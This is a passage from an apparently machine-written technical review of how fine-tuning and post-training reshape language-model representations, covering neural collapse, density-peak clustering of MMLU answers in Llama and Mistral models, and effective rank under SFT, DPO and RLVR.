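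The larger concern is that the study may not have measured the single vector that feeds the classification head, which is where Papyan and colleagues found collapse. Its BERT vectors had 98,304 dimensions on MultiNLI and 168,960 on CivilComments, which match 128 and 220 token vectors of 768 numbers each, joined end to end. Its ResNet-50 vectors had 100,352 dimensions, which matches 2,048 features at 49 positions in the image, before the network averages them. Photographs of waterbirds could have nearly identical averages while the features at each position still depended on where the bird was. The study is therefore good evidence that the last layer as a whole doesn't collapse, but weaker evidence about the vector that feeds the head.

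### Structure inside an apparently collapsed class

Even when the summary vectors collapse, the remaining variation may contain information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and training a ResNet-18 from scratch on only the merged labels. By the usual measures, the summary vectors collapsed to five points in the expected arrangement. But images from the same original class were still closer to each other than to images from the class merged with theirs.

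Early in training, the representations also formed ten groups, one for each original class, although the network had only five labels. The groups later drew together in pairs. In t-SNE plots of a single merged class, the two original classes were still clearly separate after 1,000 passes through the data.

Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, a further test that they call cluster-and-linear-probe is more convincing:

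1. Take the training images of one merged class and reduce their last-layer representations to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Divide the points into two clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Repeating this for all five merged classes gives ten reconstructed labels.
3. Train a linear classifier on the full representations, using the reconstructed labels.
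4. Test it on the original ten-class test set, trying every way of matching reconstructed labels to real ones and keeping the best result.

The classifier reached more than 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had split each merged class at random, the classifier would have scored about 50 per cent, so choosing the best match between clusters and original classes can't explain the result. The only outside information was that each merged class contained two original classes.

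Collapse and hidden structure can coexist because measures of collapse compare the spread within a class with the distance between classes. Suppose two merged classes lie 10 units apart. Each contains two original classes whose centroids are 0.1 apart, with points about 0.01 from their own centroids. Every point then lies about 0.05 from the centroid of its merged class, so collapse looks almost complete. But the two original classes are still well separated, with a Fisher score of 0.1/0.02, or 5. A linear classifier can use large weights to magnify the small difference between them.

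How much structure survives depends on the data, the architecture and the training settings. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also trained networks on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes come with 20 natural groupings. Within the vehicle group, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers formed the groups at random, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. They found the hidden structure in the ResNet and DenseNet architectures but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

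All these networks were trained from scratch. A pretrained model starts with far more structure than its new labels require and usually trains for much less time, so fine-tuning should preserve at least as much structure. In a similar experiment by Zhou and Srikumar, BERT was fine-tuned on part-of-speech labels and kept most of its information about preposition meanings, even though the training labels did not distinguish them.

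*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) looks for remaining structure without using task labels. It groups token representations by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and compares the clusters before and after fine-tuning in three models on three tasks. In the lower layers, the clusters continued to match general linguistic concepts from pretraining. In the higher layers, they shifted towards the task, and some became associated with a particular output label. Because these are clusters of individual tokens, they don't show whether the vector for a whole sentence collapses, but they suggest that the higher layers of a fine-tuned model still distinguish more than the output labels.

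### Why next-token prediction is different

A language model in pretraining is also a classifier, with one class for every token that could come next. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which collapse normally appears, and language modelling violates all of them. There are far more classes than dimensions, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. Some tokens are much more common than others. The same context can be followed by different tokens, and training usually makes at most a few passes through the data.

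The most fundamental obstacle is that different tokens can follow the same context. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, in which a comma follows "Once upon a time" in about three-quarters of cases. A decoder produces identical vectors for identical contexts, so the vector for "Once upon a time" belongs to the comma class in some stories and to other classes in the rest, and it can't lie at several centroids at once. It also has to differ from the vector for a context that a comma almost always follows, or the model would give both contexts the same next-token probabilities. The vectors within the comma class must therefore vary.

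Wu and Papyan found movement towards collapse in 230 small models with up to 205 million parameters. With larger models and longer training, within-class variability fell and the class centroids spread more evenly around their common centre. Direct alignment between centroids and unembedding vectors did not improve with scale, although it became more uniform across tokens. Validation performance improved alongside these changes, but we can't infer from this how much variability remains in models trained on ordinary text.

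Abrahao measured this in 14 pretrained models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The study collected vectors from the layer before the last on Wikipedia text, grouped them by the token that actually came next, and sorted these tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their centroids. The total variance then divides exactly into three parts:

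$$\overline{\|h-\mu_G\|^2} = \overline{\|h-\mu_c\|^2} + \overline{\|\mu_c-m_k\|^2} + \overline{\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2}$$

The bars stand for averages over all the vectors. For each vector $h$, $\mu_c$ is the centroid of the next token, $m_k$ is the mean of that token's category, and $\mu_G$ is the overall mean. The three terms on the right are the variance within tokens, between tokens in a category, and between categories. Variance within a token comes from differences in context, such as the different passages that can precede "the".

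| Model | Within token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Context accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category centroids lie almost on one line. The share did not rise or fall consistently with model size. It also barely changed when Abrahao extended the analysis of eight models from about 500 common tokens to roughly 25,000.

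Abrahao argues that this spread is necessary storage and not incomplete collapse, and proves a minimum for the simplest case. Suppose a category contains only two tokens, such as "is" and "was". Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of "is" within the category, $I$ the amount of information that the context gives about the choice, and $R$ an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The mean squared distance $D$ of the representations from their centre must then satisfy

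$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

If the context never affects the choice, $I$ is zero and the points may coincide. Otherwise, the gap between the two logits must vary across contexts, which requires the representations to vary too.

The bound rules out complete collapse, but it explains little of the observed spread. In 286 token pairs from four of the models, the variance in the relevant direction was typically 21 times the minimum the bound requires. Only the part of within-category variance due to differences between token centroids followed the amount of contextual information; the total did not. Much of the remaining spread may help the model choose between categories or predict later tokens.

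Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models and no instruction-tuned versions. The results therefore indicate how much variation fine-tuning could collapse and why training on ordinary text can't remove all of it, but they don't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

Narrow fine-tuning can remove most of the obstacles to collapse. When developers train a decoder to answer MMLU questions with a letter, the last position has four likely classes instead of tens of thousands. Each question has one correct letter, and the classes are balanced if the letters are about equally common. With enough training, the representations of questions from 57 subjects could gather around four points, though the experiments with merged labels suggest that some grouping by subject might remain.

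## How separate density peaks form in later layers

A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions only has to produce one of four letters, so its representations might gather into four groups near the output. Doimo and colleagues looked for density peaks in the representations of MMLU questions at every layer without using labels, then compared the peaks with the questions' subjects and answer letters. Class centroids can't show whether such groups form, because the questions with the answer B have a centroid even if they are scattered among the others.

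Their method, Advanced Density Peaks, comes from *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018). The method estimates how many dimensions the points really occupy, uses that number to estimate the density around each point, then looks for peaks separated by sparser regions.

### Counting dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them with little loss of information. Dots on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, the vectors at one layer may contain 4,096 numbers each and still lie on a curved surface of about 15 dimensions.

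The distances between neighbours give an estimate of this dimension. If the density is even, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows in proportion to $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the 32nd nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the 16th. The larger ball contains twice as many points, so $\mu^d \approx 2$ and

$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log \mu}$$

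The 32nd neighbour is about 41 per cent further away than the 16th in two dimensions, but only about 4 per cent further away in sixteen dimensions.

A single ratio is a noisy estimate, so Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derived the probability of each possible ratio. Their estimator, Gride, chooses the $d$ that makes the observed ratios of all the points most likely. For neighbours of rank $k$ and $2k$, each point contributes

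$$L(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{d(2k-1)+1}}$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An older estimator used only the two nearest neighbours, which made it more sensitive to noise. Doimo and colleagues chose $k = 16$ because their estimates rose up to that value, levelled off and then fell.

### Peaks, saddles and the merge test

The density at a point is the number of neighbours divided by the volume they occupy. For $N$ points, with the 16th neighbour of point $i$ at distance $r_i$,

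$$\rho_i = \frac{16}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^{\,d}}$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The difference in log density between two points is then $d \log(r_j/r_i)$. Suppose the 16th neighbour is 10 per cent further away at $j$ than at $i$. Point $i$ is then 1.2 times as dense as $j$ in two dimensions and 4.6 times as dense in sixteen. If we used all 4,096 dimensions of the vectors, the ratio would be a number with 170 digits. The method avoids this by using the intrinsic dimension, and it proceeds as follows:

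1. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all of its 16 nearest neighbours and is not itself among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser point.
2. Assign every other point to the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each point climbs towards a peak.
3. Find the points on the border between each pair of touching clusters. The densest of them is the saddle, like the pass between two mountains.
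4. Merge two clusters if the peak of one is not significantly denser than the saddle, and repeat until every remaining peak passes the test.

The last step is necessary because random samples always contain small clumps. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, an earlier study of image networks, merge a peak of density $\rho^{\alpha}$ with its neighbour across a saddle of density $\rho^{\alpha\beta}$ if

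$$\log\rho^{\alpha} - \log\rho^{\alpha\beta} < 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

$Z$ sets how strict the test is. With $k = 16$ and $Z = 1.6$, the values used in the MMLU study, the right-hand side is about 1.58, so a peak survives if it is at least 4.8 times as dense as the saddle. A peak with a density of 100 would merge across a saddle with a density of 30 but not one of 10.

An older version of the method left the choice of peaks to the user. *DADApy* (2022), the paper on the software that Doimo and colleagues used, calls this an obvious source of errors. The user still has to choose $Z$, however. D'Errico and colleagues explain that a low value keeps some random clumps as peaks, while a high value may erase real ones.

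K-means would be a poor substitute. It returns as many clusters as the user specifies, even from a single round cloud, and it divides the space with flat boundaries, which cut through long or curved groups. D'Errico and colleagues tested their method on points arranged in two spirals, which neither k-means nor any comparison of centroids can separate. At $Z = 3$ the method recovered the spirals well. At lower values it broke them into more pieces, but the heights of the saddles still showed which pieces belonged together.

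### How to read an Adjusted Rand Index

To compare density peaks with labels, Doimo and colleagues use the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI). It considers every pair of points and counts an agreement if the two share both a cluster and a label, or share neither. It then corrects for the agreements expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{expected agreements}}{\text{all pairs} - \text{expected agreements}}$$

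Suppose four questions have the answer A and four have B. One cluster contains three A's and one B, and the other contains one A and three B's. There are 28 pairs of questions. Six share both a cluster and a letter, and ten share neither, which makes 16 agreements. Shuffling the letters at random would give 14.3 on average, so the ARI is (16 − 14.3)/(28 − 14.3), or 0.125.

Each cluster is 75 per cent pure, yet the ARI is close to zero. This is partly because the sample is tiny. With thousands of questions in the same proportions, the ARI would be 0.25. The index also falls when a class splits across clusters. If the four A's and the four B's each split into two pairs, all four clusters would be pure, but the ARI would be only 0.36. A low ARI can therefore mean mixed clusters, divided classes or both.

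### Six models and 9,181 questions

Doimo and colleagues took up to 200 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test set, 9,181 in all. They recorded the last token's vector at every layer of six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They tested each original model with zero to five solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), which leaves the weights unchanged. They also fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,065 or 1,439 other MMLU questions and tested it without examples.

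They chose the amount of training so that fine-tuning and five examples would give similar accuracy. These are the percentages of correct answers on the full test set, and on the training questions after fine-tuning:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37.5 | 45.9 | 50.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama2-13b | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
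| Llama2-70b | 65.5 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 55.9 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 96.4 |
| Llama3-8b | 62.1 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 94.8 |
| Llama3-70b | 75.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 93.8 |

The two methods reach similar accuracy except in Llama2-7b, so differences in geometry between them don't simply reflect differences in accuracy. Four of the models also answered more than 90 per cent of their training questions correctly, but a far smaller share of the test questions. The density analysis used only test questions, so any peaks it found were not just memorized training examples.

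### A change in the middle of the network

In Llama3-8b, which has 32 layers, the geometry changed abruptly around layer 17. The intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a maximum near layer 16. That maximum was about 14 for the original model with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The dimension then fell sharply over the next three layers. After that, it continued to decline gradually with examples in the prompt, but rose again towards the output without them.

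The number of density peaks fell at the same depth. The first half of the network had 60 to 70 peaks when the prompt contained examples and fewer than 40 when it didn't. After layer 16, every condition had 10 to 20. The peaks also became less distinct. Doimo and colleagues measured distinctness by the share of core points, which are denser than the lowest saddle and so clearly belong to one cluster. Before the transition, this share was about 0.6 with examples in the prompt, but about 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and in the original model without examples.

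The other models changed similarly, although the maximum in intrinsic dimension was weaker in the Llama 2 family and absent in Llama2-7b. The fall in the number of peaks may be partly an effect of the method. Log density differences are proportional to the intrinsic dimension, so when the dimension falls by a third, the same relative distances give log density differences a third smaller, and more peaks get merged. This effect can't explain why the remaining peaks match different labels from before.

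### Subjects in the early layers

With five examples in the prompt, the density peaks in the early layers corresponded closely to the subjects of the questions. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the clusters and the subjects reached 0.82 in Llama3-8b, 0.72 in Llama3-70b and 0.63 in Mistral, but stayed below 0.27 when the prompt contained no examples. In layer 4 of Llama3-8b, 75 of the 77 clusters had more than 80 per cent of their points from one subject.

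The saddles between these clusters reflected relationships between the subjects. Doimo and colleagues built a tree by first joining the clusters with the highest saddles between them. Medicine and biology formed one branch, mathematics, physics and chemistry another, and philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes a third.

Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the models to recognize subjects earlier and more accurately. Text shared between prompts could account for part of the result. MMLU supplies only five solved examples per subject, and the researchers' slides show a prompt that names its subject and takes its examples from that subject. Two five-example prompts on abstract algebra would therefore differ only in the order of the examples and in the final question. An early attention layer that did little more than average over the prompt would give them similar vectors.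 Shared text is a weaker explanation for the tree, although related subjects also share vocabulary. Using examples from unrelated subjects would help to distinguish the effect of subject recognition from that of shared text.

Fine-tuning hardly produced this structure. In Llama3-8b, Doimo and colleagues varied $Z$ in the layers where the clusters matched the subjects best. The table gives the ARI with subjects, followed by the number of clusters:

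| Condition | Z = 0 | Z = 1.6 | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.28 (70) | 0.15 (34) | 0.02 (13) |
| Five examples | 0.72 (110) | 0.82 (77) | 0.81 (57) |
| Fine-tuned | 0.35 (69) | 0.23 (34) | 0.05 (17) |

The peaks that formed with five examples survived even a strict test, so deep valleys must separate them. In the other two conditions, most peaks disappeared at $Z = 4$, and many clusters mixed several subjects even with no merging, at $Z = 0$. The fine-tuned model still matched the subjects slightly better than the original model without examples at every setting. These results give no sign that fine-tuning on letters erased subject information from the early layers.

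### Answer letters in the later layers

After the transition the order reversed, and fine-tuning produced the clearest groups. Four or five large clusters, each dominated by one answer letter, appeared in the second half of the fine-tuned models' layers. They contained more than 70 per cent of the questions between layers 20 and 30 of Llama3-8b, more than 65 per cent between layers 21 and 30 of Mistral, and more than 90 per cent between layers 45 and 75 of Llama3-70b, which has 80 layers. The most common letter in these clusters accounted for over 90 per cent of the points in Llama3-8b and Mistral and over 70 per cent in Llama3-70b.

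The ARI with the correct answer letters was nevertheless modest, at about 0.2 for Mistral, 0.25 for Llama3-8b and 0.45 for Llama3-70b. Such scores look weak until one takes the models' mistakes into account. Suppose that the clusters matched the letters a model chose perfectly, that it chose correctly on a share $p$ of the questions, and that its errors were spread evenly over the other letters. If the four letters are equally common and there are many questions, the ARI with the correct letters would be

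$$\left(\frac{4p-1}{3}\right)^2$$

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | ARI if clusters matched the chosen letters | Reported ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 65% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama3-70b | 79% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7b | 60% | 0.22 | 0.2 |

The reported ARI values are close to what clusters defined by the model's own choices would give. They therefore seem to fall short of 1 mostly because the model answers some questions wrongly, not because the clusters are blurred. Other arrangements could produce the same ARI, but the purity figures support this interpretation. Doimo and colleagues don't specify whether the 90 per cent refers to correct or chosen letters, but it almost certainly refers to chosen ones. If it meant correct letters in Llama3-8b, and the model answered according to the clusters, the large clusters alone would account for 63 percentage points of its 65 per cent accuracy.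 The model would then be right on only about 6 per cent of the remaining questions, far below chance.

The original Llama3-8b did not form separate clusters for the answer letters, even with five examples in the prompt. With those examples, one cluster contained 70 per cent of the questions in the last layers, and the ARI with the correct letters stayed below 0.05. Without examples, four clusters contained 70 per cent of the questions, but each had a roughly equal mixture of letters. The original model with five examples was still about as accurate as the fine-tuned one (65.1 and 64.8 per cent), so good answers do not require separate density peaks for the letters. This fits the geometry of the output step, where the answer depends only on which side of the boundary a representation is on.

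### Prompting and fine-tuning at 70 billion parameters

Prompting with examples and fine-tuning gave more similar results in Llama3-70b. With examples in the prompt, about 80 per cent of the questions fell into five large clusters between layers 40 and 77. In four of these clusters, the most common answer letter accounted for more than 90 per cent of the questions. The ARI between the clusters and the correct letters was between 0.35 and 0.40, compared with about 0.45 after fine-tuning. The results of the two methods also converged in Llama2-70b, but less strongly.

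Doimo and colleagues suggest that prompting and fine-tuning produce more similar geometry in more accurate models, but accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Without examples, Llama3-70b answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than the fine-tuned Llama3-8b, yet its ARI with the answer letters fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in the later layers. Examples may matter because they show the model that it should answer with a letter, or because they make it more confident in its choice. With only two models of this size, both from the Llama family, the effects of size, accuracy and pretraining can't be separated.

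### Which neighbours change

Doimo and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning rearranged the questions at each layer. They used neighbourhood overlap, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one representation to the other:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number of shared neighbours of point } i}{k}$$

If 5 of a question's 16 nearest neighbours are the same before and after fine-tuning, its overlap is 0.31. Unlike CKA, overlap depends only on which points are close together, not on their large-scale arrangement.

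In Llama3-8b and Mistral, the nearest-neighbour overlap between the original and fully fine-tuned models fell from 0.5 to roughly 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama3-70b, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. This agrees with other evidence that later layers change most, and the sharpest drop occurs at the same depth as the change in density peaks. But an overlap of 0.5 means that half of the nearest neighbours differed before the transition, so fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers considerably. An overlap of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two unrelated arrangements of 9,181 questions would share less than 1 per cent of their neighbours in groups of a few dozen.

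Based on these results, Doimo and colleagues suggested that LoRA should use higher ranks in the later layers and leave the early ones mostly unchanged. But in training experiments by Billa and by Zhao and colleagues, the layers that changed most were not reliably the best ones to train, which is evidence against such a simple rule.

### Output letters or richer concepts

The letter clusters group MMLU questions by the answer letter the model is about to give, regardless of what the answer means. B may stand for nitrogen in one question and for a legal doctrine in the next, and the two questions share only the position of the right option and the token the model has to produce. The clusters are therefore not evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model new concepts.

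The clusters could follow either the answer's letter or its position, because B is always the second option in these prompts. Doimo and colleagues did not separate the two. One could test this by relabeling the options, for example as C, A, D and B, and checking whether a question moves to the cluster for its answer's new letter.

The representations may still contain information other than the answer letter. The centroids of four letters span at most three dimensions, but the reported intrinsic dimensions lie between 4 and 22, so representations of questions with the same letter must still differ. The clusters have therefore not undergone neural collapse. The differences could reflect the questions' subjects, as in the image networks that kept the original classes separate inside merged ones. Density clustering at $Z = 1.6$ would miss such subgroups if only shallow valleys separated them.

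### Confidence and the sharpness of peaks

Doimo and colleagues attribute the sharper peaks to the models' confidence. When a model is unsure, its final vector tends to lie near the boundary between two letters, and many such vectors fill the space between the groups. As confidence grows, the vectors move away from the boundaries, leaving few vectors between the groups. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 51 per cent on every question is as accurate as one that gives it 99 per cent, but only the second is likely to have clear peaks.

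This account fits how cross-entropy works, because the loss keeps pushing points away from the decision boundary after the model already answers correctly. Llama3-8b made six passes through its training questions and got almost 95 per cent of them right, so there was plenty of opportunity for training to increase its confidence, but Doimo and colleagues did not measure confidence directly. A direct test could compare fine-tuned and prompted models on questions they answer with equally high probability. If the peaks then looked alike, fine-tuning would have changed mainly the models' confidence.

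Confidence at the output also doesn't fully explain why the letter clusters appear so early. In Llama3-8b they are present by layer 20, twelve layers before the end. For many questions, the middle layers seem to select a letter, and the remaining layers carry that choice forward.

### Density in many dimensions

Density estimates become less reliable as the intrinsic dimension rises, because the points become sparse. A regular grid of 9,181 points would have about 96 points along each side in two dimensions but fewer than two in sixteen. A point's 16 nearest neighbours then extend over a large part of the cloud, so the estimate averages over both peaks and valleys.

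The merge test also depends on small differences in distance. In two dimensions, a peak passes at $Z = 1.6$ if the 16th neighbour is more than twice as far away at the saddle as at the peak. In sixteen dimensions, a difference of about 10 per cent is enough. Using more neighbours reduces random error, but only if the density is roughly constant among them, which is less likely in a wider neighbourhood.

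Doimo and colleagues report that density estimates can be reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, depending on the data. Most of the layers they study have a dimension below 16, but the fine-tuned Llama3-8b reaches 21 near the transition, so its cluster count there is among the least certain results. They also use one dimension for each layer, although clusters within a layer could have different dimensions.

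The choice of $Z$ adds further uncertainty. In Llama3-8b, changing $Z$ by 2.1 changed the ARI with answer letters by about 0.3. That is more than the fine-tuned model's ARI at the default setting, although Doimo and colleagues describe the results as robust to small variations. ARI values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same $Z$.

### The opposite pattern in an image network

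In the earlier study of image networks, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues used nearly the same clustering method and found that the number of peaks grew towards the output. They analyzed ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained to recognize ImageNet categories, using 300 photographs from each of 300 categories. The input had two large peaks, roughly one for light images and one for dark images. These had merged into a single peak by layer 34. By layer 97 two new peaks had formed, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artefacts, and they still contained 97 per cent of the images at layer 142.

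The two large peaks then broke up within about ten layers. Groups of similar categories, such as dogs, arachnids and four-wheeled vehicles, separated first, followed by the individual categories. The ARI with the 300 categories rose from 0 to 0.55, while the ARI with the division into animals and artefacts fell from 0.22 to 0. The share of an image's nearest neighbours that belonged to its own category rose from 0.10 to 0.72.

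ResNet152 went from one peak to hundreds, while Llama3-8b with examples in the prompt went from 60 or 70 to fewer than 20. The difference makes sense if the peaks near the output follow the labels a network must produce, because ResNet152 has to distinguish hundreds of categories and the language model has to choose among four letters. The image result can't show whether the late peaks represent output labels or concepts, because a label such as "spider" is both. The language models provide a better test because answer letters have no meaning of their own. In these models, the late peaks follow the output.

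The image study also shows that the sharpness of a transition depends on the data and the measure. The jump was sharp for ImageNet but more gradual for CIFAR-10 and altered images of handwritten digits, both of which have only ten classes. In ResNet152, linear CKA with the output layer, which reflects the large-scale arrangement of the data, rose steadily from the early layers. Overlap between local neighbourhoods and those in the output layer stayed near zero up to layer 142, then rose suddenly.

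### Replications and extensions

Doimo and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama3-8b on about 6,700 questions from outside MMLU, mostly on science and mathematics. The intrinsic dimension peaked at the same depth, around layers 15 and 16. With five-example prompts, questions again clustered by subject in the early layers, with an ARI above 0.8. After fine-tuning, the ARI between the later-layer clusters and the correct answer letters was about 0.15, higher than with prompting. The fine-tuned model answered 58 per cent of these questions correctly, so even clusters that perfectly matched its answers would have had an ARI of about 0.19.

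*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) provides independent support for the change in the middle of the network. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi used Gride and two other methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. The dimension usually rose, peaked and then fell, most clearly in the feed-forward outputs and more gradually in the residual stream. When they converted the vectors at intermediate layers into next-token predictions, they found that in most models, confident answers began to appear close to the layer where the dimension peaked, and adding examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper.

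This fits the early appearance of letter clusters in Llama3-8b, but Joshi and colleagues studied dimension and confidence, not density peaks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the density peaks of ResNet152 again, so it doesn't add an independent test either. The finding that fine-tuning produces sharper letter clusters than prompting still appears to rest on one group's work with six models, only one of which was tested on a second set of questions.

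## How the training objective affects the geometry

The letter clusters in the Llama and Mistral models came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which rewards one exact token. Developers of chat and reasoning models usually follow SFT with an objective that accepts many answers, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These objectives could change the geometry of the same model in other ways.

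DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each answer, let $r$ be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability now and its probability before DPO began, multiplied by a constant. With $r_w$ for the preferred answer and $r_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, with two whole answers in place of the possible next tokens.

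In RLVR, a program scores the model's own answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. The model therefore learns from text it already tends to produce, whereas SFT often uses text written by people or other models. Ren and colleagues showed that, in classifiers, larger initial errors allow representations to move further, so one might expect SFT to move them more than RLVR does.

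### Effective rank and spectral decay

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compared the objectives by how evenly the hidden representations spread over the available directions. They took the last token's vector at the final layer for thousands of texts and computed the covariance matrix of the resulting cloud. Its eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

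$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe equals 10 if ten directions have the same variance and the rest have none. It approaches 1 if a single direction has nearly all the variance. The spectral decay exponent, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. It is the value of $\alpha$ that best fits

$$\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Three clouds in four dimensions show how the measures relate:

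| Eigenvalues | alpha-ReQ | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 2 | 2.4 |

Neither measure uses labels, and effective rank can fall when classes separate. Suppose two classes of equal size overlap completely in a round cloud with a variance of 1 in each of four directions, which gives a RankMe of 4. If training moves their centroids 4 units apart, the variance along that line rises to 5 and RankMe falls to 2.9. Separating many classes in different directions can instead raise RankMe.

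RankMe can also rise because the variance in a dominant direction shrinks. With a variance of 90 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others, RankMe is 1.7. Halving the large variance raises it to 2.4, even though the other ten variances stay the same.

### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3.1, an open instruction-following model, by training Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They call the expansion "entropy-seeking" and the contraction "compression-seeking", although none of the three objectives directly rewards either.

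One proposed explanation for the rise in effective rank during DPO is that DPO resembles contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. In earlier work on images, effective rank grew as networks learned more directions that separated the two. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one non-matching example, but this similarity doesn't prove that the same process raises the rank in a language model.

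A single sequence of training stages also can't separate the effect of an objective from the effects of its data and its position in the sequence. RLVR came last, after two stages had already raised the effective rank, and used tasks with checkable answers. Isolating the objective would require starting SFT, DPO and RLVR from the same checkpoint and training on the same problems.

It is also unclear how much a model's answers change when its RankMe changes. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations of OLMo-2-7B, a pretrained model. Its accuracy on SciQ, a science test with four options per question, fell from 97.0 to 96.6 per cent. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent. They conclude that researchers should measure the whole spectrum, not just the top directions. RankMe includes every direction but weights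 them by variance, so a change in a few dominant directions can alter it considerably without affecting the answers.

### Sensitivity to the training data

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the expansion during SFT reflects memorization of particular instructions, which would make the model less robust on other data. They tested this on OLMo-2-1B instead of Tülu, using checkpoints from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a collection of about 161,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model's loss on new Anthropic-HH conversations fell steadily, but its loss on AlpacaFarm, another set of instructions and responses, levelled off or rose slightly.

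Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge which copy answered the same prompts better. The Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining lengthened. They take this as evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data matters more for models with longer pretraining. These models also had a higher effective rank.

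The experiment varied the length of pretraining and kept the objective fixed, so it doesn't show that SFT makes a model more sensitive than DPO or RLVR would. It also doesn't show that a higher effective rank causes the sensitivity, because longer pretraining changes much else in a model. The lower win rate could be partly because the AlpacaFarm copies benefited more from longer pretraining.

### Sixteen attempts and 256 attempts

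The evidence on RLVR concerns the range of problems a model can solve if it may try many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Li and colleagues drew 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics questions. If $c$ of the 512 are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{512-c}{k}\Big/\binom{512}{k}$$

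After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from. At pass@256, both the DPO model and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint did better than the final model.

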